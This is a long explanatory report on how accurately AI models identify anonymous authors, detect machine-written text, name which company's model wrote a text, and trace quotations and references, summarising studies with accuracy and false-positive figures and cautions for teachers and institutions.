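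So an answer that looks like a weak guess can be quite strong evidence. For example, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a signed review in *Nature Sustainability* to the researcher Caspar Kaiser with only 27% confidence.

This works only for a model whose confidence someone has tested. Of the answers that passed the same 25% cut-off, Opus 5.5 got 76% right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 52% right. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an openly available Chinese model, 72% of answers passed the cut-off, but only 7% of those were right.

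The team also tested whether Fable 5.2 gave consistent answers by running it five times on the Reddit comments. It gave a valid answer every time for 1,240 comments. Accuracy stayed close to 30% across runs, but the model gave the same name in all five runs for only 404 of those comments (33%).

The model gave the same name in all five runs for 404 comments, and that name was right for 310 of them (77%). Agreement across runs is therefore a good sign, but for the other 94 the model gave the same wrong name five times. Repeated runs, like repeated flags from a detector, are not independent evidence. Disagreement is more informative, since the right name came up at least once for only 146 of the 836 comments with changing answers.

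### When most possible authors are unknown to the model

The 87% figure comes from a particular mix of texts, many of them by people who write a lot in public. The base-rate problem that affects detectors applies here too. The figure depends on the share of texts by familiar authors, just as the reliability of a detector's flags depends on the share of essays that involve cheating.

Suppose Fable 5.2 reads 1,000 texts like those in the test. It names someone with a confidence of at least 25% in 250 cases, of which about 217 are right and 33 wrong. Now suppose another collection has only a fraction *k* as many texts by writers whom the model can recognise, and the number of confident mistakes stays the same. The share of confident names that are right becomes

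$$\frac{217k}{217k+33}$$

| Texts by recognisable writers, compared with the test | Right names | Wrong names | Names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 217 | 33 | 87% |
| A tenth | 22 | 33 | 40% |
| A hundredth | 2 | 33 | 6% |

A school or an ordinary workplace may well be closer to the bottom row than the top. The model's answers would be worded just as confidently, and the user could not tell from a single answer which row applies.

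The assumption about mistakes is the weak point of this calculation. If nearly all of the 33 confident mistakes involved writers partly familiar to the model, the mistakes would become rarer along with the right answers, and the 87% would still be about right. If texts by unfamiliar writers produce more confident mistakes than other texts do, the true figures would be worse than those in the table. Desai and colleagues don't report how many of the confident mistakes involved unfamiliar writers, which is the number needed to settle the question.

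Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) agree with the table's assumption in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over from test profiles to ordinary ones, even if the rate of right guesses does not. They also note that if few of the people being sought are in the pool, any guess is probably wrong.

### Tests with web search, candidates or labels

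Lermen and colleagues studied a related task in which systems worked from a person's whole history of posts instead of a single text, could search the web or a pool of candidates, and were allowed to give no answer.

With web search, a system correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67%) of Hacker News, a technology forum, and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed such direct clues for the test. People who try to hide would presumably be harder to find. Given 33 anonymised interviews with scientists, the system offered 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them correct but couldn't be certain.

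In another test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At a setting where 99% of its matches were right, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles. An older method without a language model found 0.1%. At a setting where 90% of matches were right, expanding the pool from 1,000 accounts to the full set only reduced the share found from 68% to 55%. However, every profile had a true match in the pool, which a real investigator could not assume.

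These systems depended mainly on facts people let slip about themselves. When the team matched Reddit users by the films they had discussed in different forums, the success rate at the 90% setting ranged from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. An 800-word school essay is much more like the one-film case. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could attribute the teacher's unsigned essay, though anyone with a long posting history has reason to worry.

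The teacher does have a list of names and a sample from each pupil. Methods that compare samples, such as the probability scoring of Miralles-González and colleagues, don't depend on the writer appearing in the model's training data.

Lee shows how much a short list of candidates can exaggerate a model's ability. Three community-college students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. Six models had to match each answer to a label giving the writer's age and sex. Lee chose answers that defy expectations. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets.

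Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, matched 94% of the answers correctly. But when Lee removed the labels and asked for the teenager's age, only 26% of its estimates were within three years of the true age or gave a range that included it. It had apparently relied partly on ruling out the other two labels. Three of the models did no better than chance even with the labels, though their average stated confidence was 73 to 88%. They usually attributed the teenager's answer to an adult.

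Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee said in the prompt that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. A teacher would naturally include that kind of detail.

The study used only three short texts on one topic, so it can't show how often models make such mistakes in general. No one can check the recorded ages against the signed originals, which have been lost. But the study shows that a model can be very confident and systematically wrong about a pupil who writes formally because a teacher will read the text.

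### Kelsey Piper's tests and the next model version

Many people first heard of this ability from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, she gave it 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series, and it named her as the author. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers.

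Piper took sensible precautions to keep account information from affecting the answers. She used a private session with no stored information about her, had a friend repeat tests on his own computer, and tried the bare programming interface. When one reader ran the test, Claude kept naming other writers until he noticed that he had listed many of them in his account settings. After he deleted the list, it named Piper every time.

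Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. Given messages that a close friend had written in a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, Piper herself and another close friend of the author. It also attributed a different friend's writing to yet another friend. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up habits of style from their social circle. If she is right, a model that can't identify the author may name an acquaintance who writes more in public, and the acquaintance will seem a very believable suspect.

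One correct answer of this kind is good evidence that the ability exists, because a model is very unlikely to guess the right name by luck. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because people are more likely to report successes than failures. Another reader pointed out that Piper had played this guessing game with earlier models, so a new one might have learned that she is a good guess whenever somebody plays it. This objection applies much less to the experiments by Desai and colleagues, because they involved thousands of authors.

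Anthropic released the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, at the end of May, and some users reported that the ability was gone. One minor internet writer whom Opus 4.7 had often recognised said that Opus 4.8 refused far more often and was never right when it did guess. Opus 4.8 identified a better-known writer from 500 words of one unpublished piece, but its first twenty guesses for another piece, which Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly, did not include him.

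Users disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to decline, the new version was worse at some tasks, or the change was partly chance. A handful of trials by people who already knew the answer can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither a refusal nor a wrong answer shows whether the model could have identified the author.

The controlled tests confirm that results can change quickly between versions. Accuracy on the Reddit comments rose from 17% with Opus 5.5 to 31% with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later. Someone whom today's model can't recognise may therefore be recognised by next year's.

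### Can the explanations be relied on?

Chat models readily explain why they chose a name, and their explanations can sound expert. Piper thought some of the ones she got were nonsense. Claude said that effective altruists, members of a movement concerned with doing the most good, famously love the film in her review, which she doubted. ChatGPT said that her application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. She thought the models pick up on tiny habits of prose and then make up an explanation of how they identified the author.

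Desai and colleagues found the explanations more accurate than that. They collected 20,000 explanations that four models, not including Fable 5.2, had given for ICML reviews, and extracted the claims checkable against outside sources. Of the 5,414 claims they could assess, 96% were supported. Gemini 4 Argon checked the claims using web search, including some it had made itself.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there was fewer than one checkable claim for every two explanations. Most of the observations described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer, so nobody could look them up.

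A true claim that a model cites as evidence may also have had nothing to do with its answer. Suppose a model names a certain researcher and adds, correctly, that she works on the topic and uses British spelling. Both facts would be just as true if the model had chosen her for some other reason, or if a colleague of hers had written the text. Citing the same evidence each time doesn't show that it led to the answer. When the team ran the same texts again, the models mostly cited the same evidence, but they agreed less about which piece had been decisive.

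The content of an explanation gives some indication of whether the answer is right. Fable 5.2 was more accurate when it discussed a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less accurate when it relied on the general layout of a review. Readers therefore have reason to distrust a name when the explanation for it would fit almost anyone.

To see how models respond to being wrong, Lee showed them the true labels after each matching test and had them explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages that Lee read, it was describing its own reasoning. Yet in the blind test it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, at 23%, and the highest confidence, at 88%. This shows that a model can describe an error very well and still be especially prone to it. Each session started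 afresh, so the study couldn't test whether admitting a mistake would have helped the model avoid the next one.

A better way to find out whether a stated reason matters is to change it and ask again. Desai and colleagues did this in their separate work on detecting machine text, where Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. They changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. At most four of the model's verdicts changed on either the prose or the ideas, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice, so the date had hardly ever decided the answer.

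Anyone who has been given a name and an explanation by a model can try the same thing by removing the self-citation or the British spelling and asking again in a new session. They can also check the cited facts. If a review cites an obscure paper by the person named, that is equally good evidence whether a model or a human reader spotted it. They can check a remark that the syntax is "characteristic" of someone only if they have writing by that person and by others to compare it with.

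## Tests of models asked whether a machine wrote a text

In 2023 there were good reasons to think nobody could reliably detect machine-written text, some of them from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI had released a detector for text from its early model GPT-2 and reported 95% accuracy. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that later evaluations found much lower accuracy, and that OpenAI released newer detectors but deleted them as evidence of errors and bias built up. In guidance quoted in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2023), OpenAI admitted that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It added that ChatGPT sometimes made up answers with "no basis in fact" when people asked whether it had written an essay.

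Tests by outside researchers were just as discouraging. Fortune (2023) reported that the detectors in the TOEFL experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues flagged 48% to 76% of writing by non-native speakers as machine-written, compared with 0% to 12% of writing by native speakers. Another study that year found 14 tools "neither accurate nor reliable". Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* describes that finding as highly cited.

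General chat models did no better at first. Desai and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which chat models favoured one label over the other and did worse than trained detectors. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs reports a small test on 100 examples, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 got 52%. In spring and summer 2025, GPT-4.1 got 71% and Claude Opus 4 got 69%. By early 2026, the best GPT and Claude models were above 90%. With only 100 examples, a score near 50% could easily be ten points off, but an error of that size is far too small to explain a rise of about 40 points.

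### What the rise from 27% to 91% measures

In the largest test of this kind, Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released by 13 companies between July 2024 and November 2026. GPT-4o (2024) scored 27%, GPT-5.2 (late 2025) scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 91%.

These figures are not accuracy at telling human from machine prose. Every document had two correct labels, one for who wrote the prose and one for who had the ideas, and a model scored only if it got both right. That gives four cases:

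| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human prose | 229 documents | 50 documents |
| AI prose | 294 documents | 287 documents |

Each case counts for a quarter of the score. Tossing a coin for each label would score 25%, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance. When the two labels are scored separately, GPT-4o got 55% on prose and 54% on ideas, while Fable 5.2 got 94% and 97%.

No other model reached 91%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 89%, GPT-6 Astra 86%, Gemini 4 Carbon 82% and Claude Opus 5.5 81%, while the best openly available model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%. Much of the spread comes from the 50 documents with AI ideas in human prose, each of which counts about six times as much as a document in the largest case. All 50 are short stories from one dataset, in which people retold a model's story in their own words. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon in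 30%.

A teacher who only wants to know whether a machine wrote an essay can ignore the score for ideas. The leading closed models performed similarly on prose, labelling it correctly in at least 99% of the wholly human documents and 95% of the wholly machine-written ones.

Among the 61 models scored on a standard index of general capability, detection accuracy rose with the score (a correlation of 0.94), so the companies that made them probably didn't set out to build detectors. Exposure to machine-written text may also have helped, since by one estimate it made up 31% of the filtered web text collected in August 2026.

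Accuracy still depends a great deal on which model a person uses. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on a larger corpus of 36,427 documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google released in July 2026, labelled 18% of the wholly human documents as machine-written. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 rarely made that mistake, but it missed 44% of the wholly machine-written documents. A teacher who reads that "AI can now detect AI" and pastes an essay into whichever free chatbot she has may get a model like one of these.

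The wording of the question mostly affected judgments about where the ideas came from. With a bare question, GPT-6.1 Sol attributed the ideas in 23% of human texts to a machine. With the full prompt, which defined the terms and required evidence, that fell to 2%. The model attributed the prose of about 3% of human texts to a machine with either prompt.

### One false flag in 9,687

Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents of trusted human origin as machine-written, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten (0.10%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged roughly 200 (2.15%).

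The "trusted" documents exclude 2,002 of the 11,689 in the corpus that were labelled as wholly human. The team dropped everything that was not in English, because they suspected that machine translation had played a part in some of it. They also dropped doubtful web pages, such as old snippets with AI-written summaries attached. These exclusions were reasonable, but they had a large effect. Carbon's accuracy on all 11,689 documents was 99.7%, which implies that it flagged about 35, nearly all of them among the excluded documents. The same calculation implies that Sol flagged about 5% of the excluded documents.

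The experiment can't show whether the models correctly identified machine-written text or whether they make more mistakes outside clean English prose. It therefore doesn't give a teacher of French or Turkish a usable false positive rate.

Texts that predate language models are the surest to be human-written, but a second doubt is that the models may have seen them in training. So the team also collected 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model in this comparison. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so the team compared each model's answers with Pangram's. Pangram labelled 812 articles human and 188 AI.

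| Model | Trusted English human texts it flagged | Newer articles it flagged that Pangram labelled human | Newer articles it flagged that Pangram labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 0.5% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not run | 1.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 3.4% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 20.6% | 75% |

Every model with a figure in both columns flagged far more of the newer articles. Desai and colleagues suggest that some of the flags may be correct, because models too new for Pangram to recognise could have written the articles. Newspapers may also use models for copy-editing, which Pangram allows up to a point but the team's definition does not. Alternatively, the models may be worse at recognising human writing they have never seen. Carbon's true false-positive rate on new human writing could therefore be from about 0.01% to 0.5%, and the range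 for Opus 5.5 is wider.

The team also tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories that people or models had written after both models' training ended. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the texts having been in the training data. But only 50 of the stories were written entirely by people, which is too few to reveal a false positive rate of 1%.

Dates in a text could be another shortcut. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. This is a poor argument, because a person may write a draft in 2019 and have a model polish it in 2026. On documents with human ideas in machine prose, Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used the argument. But the date was rarely the real reason for Opus 5.5's verdicts, which seldom changed when the team changed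 every year in the texts to 2026. Sol and Carbon changed their verdicts just as rarely, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched 29 of its 190 verdicts on ideas from human to AI, compared with eight when the team ran the same texts again.

Two of the researchers had commercial connections. Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits, and John Wieting works at Google DeepMind, which makes Carbon. The main finding does little to promote Pangram, since Sol, a chat model, now does nearly the same job for $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. But the comparison on newer articles treats Pangram's labels as correct, so it could not have shown Pangram to be wrong.

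### What other testers found

In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at recognising machine-written prose. Desai and colleagues cite the evaluation, which is a useful check because it used private writing samples that the models could not have seen in training.

Most other outside tests are of the trained detectors. In the best known, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, product reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. Chicago Booth reports that the commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 2% of human text or less, and that Pangram, one of the three, made almost no mistakes. Pangram also missed no more than 2% of the text from any of the four models that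 wrote the machine passages, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

The open-source detector did very badly. The Decoder gives its false positive rate as 30 to 69%, depending on the kind of text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, puts the top figure at 78%. By either figure, it is as bad as the tools of 2023. Someone searching for a free detector today could still end up with one like it.

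Jabarian and Imas also proposed a way for institutions to choose between detectors. The institution decides the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 0.5%. It then sets each detector's cut-off to stay under this cap and compares how much machine text each one still catches. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, only Pangram met the 0.5% cap without losing its ability to detect machine text. Comparing detectors this way is better than comparing their overall accuracy, because a school that cares mostly about false accusations can set a low cap in advance. The six genres did not include student essays, however, so a school would have to repeat the comparison on its own kind of text.

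The research group Epoch AI repeated the comparison in July 2026 with newer versions of the same three commercial tools. Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages. GPTZero also flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A tool that flags none of 495 human passages could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so this result supports the larger tests but is not strong evidence on its own.

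Companies' own accuracy figures need more care. Pangram advertises that it detects AI-generated content with 99.98% accuracy, as Indicator notes. In the corpus that Desai and colleagues used, it correctly labelled 99.9% of human documents but only 96.7% of wholly machine-written ones. That is still excellent, and missing machine-written text, its more frequent error, is safer than wrongly flagging human text. But it missed about one machine-written document in thirty, while a user who believed the advertisement would expect it to miss one in thousands.

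Turnitin's detector is harder to judge, although it is part of software that many universities already use. Chambers and Kelley recount that Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1% when the detector launched in 2023. They also report that, after the study by Liang and colleagues appeared, the company said the detector treated non-native writers significantly differently only on texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum. They describe the accuracy rates that Turnitin and its competitors advertise as largely unverified.

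Jabarian and Imas did not test Turnitin, and neither did Epoch AI or Desai and colleagues, so the good results for Pangram don't show how well Turnitin works. Even if Turnitin's claim is accurate, a rate of 1% would fail the 0.5% cap and is about ten times the rate of Opus 5.5 on clean English text. Turnitin may have improved since 2023. A university that pays for the detector could check by running it on essays that students submitted before ChatGPT existed.

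### Short and disguised texts

Detectors of every kind do worse on short texts, which contain less evidence. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram largely kept its accuracy even on passages of under 50 words, while the other tools' results varied. Pangram also did well on machine text that had been disguised with software, and the others again did less well. Epoch AI found that detectors caught plain machine text almost perfectly but missed much more of it when a model had imitated a particular author, especially in scientific writing.

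Some researchers conclude that detectors should not decide cases at all. FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) describes University of Florida experiments in which commercial detectors could not tell a model's output from human writing after a simple change to the model. Patrick Traynor, a computer science professor there, said, "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions."

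Guilty pupils can hide their use of a model from a detector, so an unflagged essay is not proof of human work. Their ability to hide is a weaker reason to doubt a flag, because it does not make innocent pupils more likely to be flagged. But when a detector misses many guilty pupils, a smaller share of its flags will be correct, and the pupils it catches will tend to be the careless ones.

### Non-native, autistic and formulaic writers

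The finding by Liang and colleagues still shapes the debate, but it may not apply to newer methods. Park and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the problem lay in how particular detectors worked. They tested 13 detectors on the same manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. The four that measure only word predictability flagged nearly every manuscript, while Binoculars flagged almost none and three other methods flagged fewer than 1%.

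A detector that flags everything probably has the wrong cut-off for academic prose, and one that flags nothing may have a cut-off that is wrong in the opposite direction. The manuscripts can't show how much machine text Binoculars would have caught. Park and colleagues tested no commercial tool or chat model. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, though it's hard to see how this could have produced such wide disagreement among the detectors.

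The corpus of Desai and colleagues, which included 657 essays by learners of English, offers some reassurance about the current tools. If these essays all counted as trusted English texts, as they should have, Carbon wrongly flagged at most one and Pangram none. The essays have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them. Even so, at most one in 657 is far below the 61.3% average on the TOEFL essays.

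Chat models may instead favour learners of English, whose mistakes could count as evidence of a human writer. Fable 5.2 correctly decided that a person had written the prose of a story about a lantern and a firefly, and its explanation gave grammatical mistakes such as "mistook greatness with size" as the deciding factor. If so, the pupils at risk would be those who write as many schools teach them to, in correct, hedged, well-organised prose that states its moral at the end, because the models' explanations treat hedging and stated morals as signs of AI. Mikros notes that literature reviews, another formulaic kind of writing, are prone to false positives.

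Autistic writers have often reported that people and detectors mistake their work for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley tested a detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts, about six times as many human texts as in the largest test of chat models. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with similar posts from general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second as machine-written. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and the autistic forums had shorter posts, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

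The grouping was rough, since some people in the general forums are autistic and some in the autism forums are not. This mixing would tend to shrink the measured gap, so the true gap may be larger. A bigger limitation is that the study used a detector OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2. The result shows that a detector can be biased against autistic writers, but we can't assume the gap is the same size for Pangram or Fable 5.2.

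### When a model has edited a person's draft

All the error rates so far were calculated by treating each text as either human-written or machine-written. Many texts are now a mix of both, and a detector's error rate on them depends on the rule chosen for labelling them.

A detector's false positive rate depends on which uses of AI are allowed. Suppose 100 pupils write their own essays, 30 of them have a chatbot tidy the grammar, and a detector flags 20 of those 30 and nobody else. If the school bans all use of AI, including for editing, the false positive rate is zero and the detector has missed ten pupils who broke the rule. If the school allows help with grammar, all 100 pupils are innocent and the same 20 flags are false positives, a rate of 20%.

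The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used follow the first school's rule and count prose as AI if a model edited it at all. Pangram's threshold for "AI-assisted" text, which it applies by matching short runs of words, is closer to the second school's rule. Because the same document could have two correct answers, the team did not score Pangram on edited texts. Its average covers three of the four cases, while the averages for chat models cover all four.

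Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon each labelled 81 to 83% of the 8,539 documents with human ideas in machine prose as AI prose. The benchmarks count all of these documents as machine text, so each model missed nearly a fifth of them. A school that allows polishing would count many of the correct answers as false accusations, though not all, because the category ranges from drafts in which a model changed 2% of the words to texts that a model wrote from a person's ideas. ProseLens, a trained detector, labelled only 46% of the same documents as AI, which is much worse by the benchmarks' definition but might suit such a school better.

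The same ambiguity affects statistics on how much text is AI-generated. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) questions an estimate that AI generated 10.86% of the articles on 246 large companies' blogs. People may have written some of those articles themselves and used a model only to make their prose more readable.

Some detectors also cannot distinguish a human editor's polish from a model's. In Park and colleagues' study, professional editing of the older manuscripts cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Company policy barred the editors from using AI to rewrite anything. Paying for proofreading could therefore make a student's work more or less likely to be flagged as machine-written, depending on which detector her university uses.

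An institution should therefore write its rule before choosing a detector. If the rule permits grammar correction, the institution needs the false positive rate for human essays with corrected grammar. A rate for untouched human essays, such as the 0.01% for Carbon, doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag corrected ones.

### Which company's model wrote it?

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell which company's model produced a text. They had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five chat models to name the source of each without a list of candidates.

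| Model giving the answer | Right company, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first column counts only texts that came from the three largest companies, so its high scores don't show how often the model is right when it names a company, which is what someone with an unsigned text needs to know. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI, because it also gave those names to many texts from smaller companies. These figures depend on the mix of texts tested. In ordinary use, most machine text probably comes from the three largest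 companies, so the answers would be right more often.

Naming the exact model is much harder, especially if it is new. Fable 5.2 correctly named the model for 64% of texts by the three oldest models but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the newer models' texts, it usually named an older model from the same company, presumably because it had learned from the older model's writing but not the newer one's.

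Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two open Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. They also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. One explanation for this pattern is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to make Grok.

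The more mundane explanation is that a model names a famous company when it doesn't recognise the style. This seems to account for most of the open models' texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, because the detectors' stated reasons included few of Claude's distinctive habits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions, because the detectors cited the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts by an earlier Kimi model to Moonshot. A separate statistical comparison of style found the same shift towards Claude. This fits the distillation hypothesis well, though it can't prove how Moonshot trained its model.

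Some of the clues are easily lost. The explanations associated GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the last "and" in a list, Claude with spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Fable 5.2 relied partly on mixed apostrophes and stray spaces when it correctly traced one story to Gemini. A pupil who retypes a chatbot's answer, or whose word processor tidies the punctuation, would erase such clues without meaning to.

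These results don't justify the old habit of asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay. A model that recognises its company's style still has no record of what it told other users. The models also had no special advantage in recognising their own company's texts. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were slightly less accurate on texts from Anthropic than on those from OpenAI and Google. Sol was most accurate on OpenAI's texts, but only because it named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text.

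## Tests of models asked where a passage comes from

When a model names the source of a passage, anyone can look up that source and compare it with the passage. Many people won't, so it still matters how often the model's answers are right, which depends on how it produces them.

A model without a search tool has to answer from what it learned in training. It typically errs by inventing a plausible title, author or link, or by crediting a real person with words they never wrote. A model with live search can find pages that were not in its training data, but it may cite a copy on another website or credit the wrong publisher. If the user supplies a suspected source, the model only has to compare two documents, but it may mistake shared phrasing for copying when both writers used the usual words for their subject.

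### Recalling who said something

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested recall with AttriBench, a collection of quotations of 5 to 30 words. One version has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Models recognise famous people's words more often, so they matched the groups by fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name. They then asked eleven models to name each quotation's author without search, and with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

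GPT-5.1 named the right person for 26.7% of the quotations, the wrong person for about 60%, and no one for about 13%, so when it named someone, it was wrong about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right person about as often as GPT-5.1. At least six of the other models did so for less than 10% of the quotations.

Both of these models were about ten percentage points more accurate on white men's quotations than on any other group's. In a second version of the test, which compared Asian, Black, Latino and white authors, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for Asian or Latino ones.

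The researchers searched Google for the exact words of 3,188 quotations together with each author's name, to check whether some groups' quotations appear with their names on fewer web pages. The counts were similar for all four groups and slightly higher for Black women, whose quotations the models attributed least accurately. Google counts are a rough guide to training data, but these make it less likely that the models were less accurate for some groups simply because they had seen those groups' quotations with their names less often.

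The gap also appeared when the prompt asked only for the context of a quotation. GPT-5.1 mentioned no author for 47% of white men's quotations and 64% of Black women's. So a pupil who asks a chatbot to explain a quotation is less likely to learn who wrote it if the author was a Black woman.

These figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in the test, and in the experiments by Desai and colleagues it recognised slightly familiar Reddit users far more often when it reasoned longer. A single sentence also contains fewer clues than a paragraph.

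### Recalling who wrote a paper

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. This is easier than tracing a passage, because the title already identifies the paper. The study used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in training data. The last column of the table is an average for the three models.

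| Citations | Share of all papers | Names given that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% |
| 65–128 | 6.4% | 90% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70% |
| More than 4,096 | 0.01% | 24% |

The "share of all papers" is a share of the 1.9 million papers from which the researchers drew their sample. The median paper in that collection had seven citations, so nearly every name the models gave for a typical paper was wrong. The models also gave too many names when a paper had few authors. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

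DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step before it answers, which can help a model use what it remembers but can't supply facts it never learned. Overall it did somewhat better than GPT-4o, but on the most cited papers both had error rates of about 36%, counting wrong and missing names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error rate of 17% on those papers.

The prompt gave the models no way to decline, so a chatbot that can say it doesn't know would presumably invent fewer names. The models may also have learned more than their answers suggest. When GPT-4o had to choose the right author list from four, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, even on papers with at most two citations. Its score fell when the wrong lists included real collaborators of the first author, which made them harder to rule out, but it stayed far above chance.

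A teacher who suspects a few sources may therefore get a better answer by listing them than by asking an open question. But the four options given to GPT-4o always included the right answer, and the teacher's list may not.

### Invented references

Models also invent whole references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references from ten models and put the invented share between 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, whose invented share was 45%. Its lower share may come partly from citing less in uncertain cases.

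Newer models sometimes cite more than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba without internet access. In every pair, the newer model invented more references per answer, and in three pairs it invented several times as many, mainly because it cited so much more. The researchers conjecture that companies now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so when the tool is missing, the models keep citing and make up the references. If so, a teacher should be especially careful with a new model whose search is switched off.

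### Finding a source with live search

The search test closest to the teacher's question is described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. In early 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each of eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link.

The eight tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The researchers had chosen only excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so pasting the passage into Google would have worked better than asking any of the tools.

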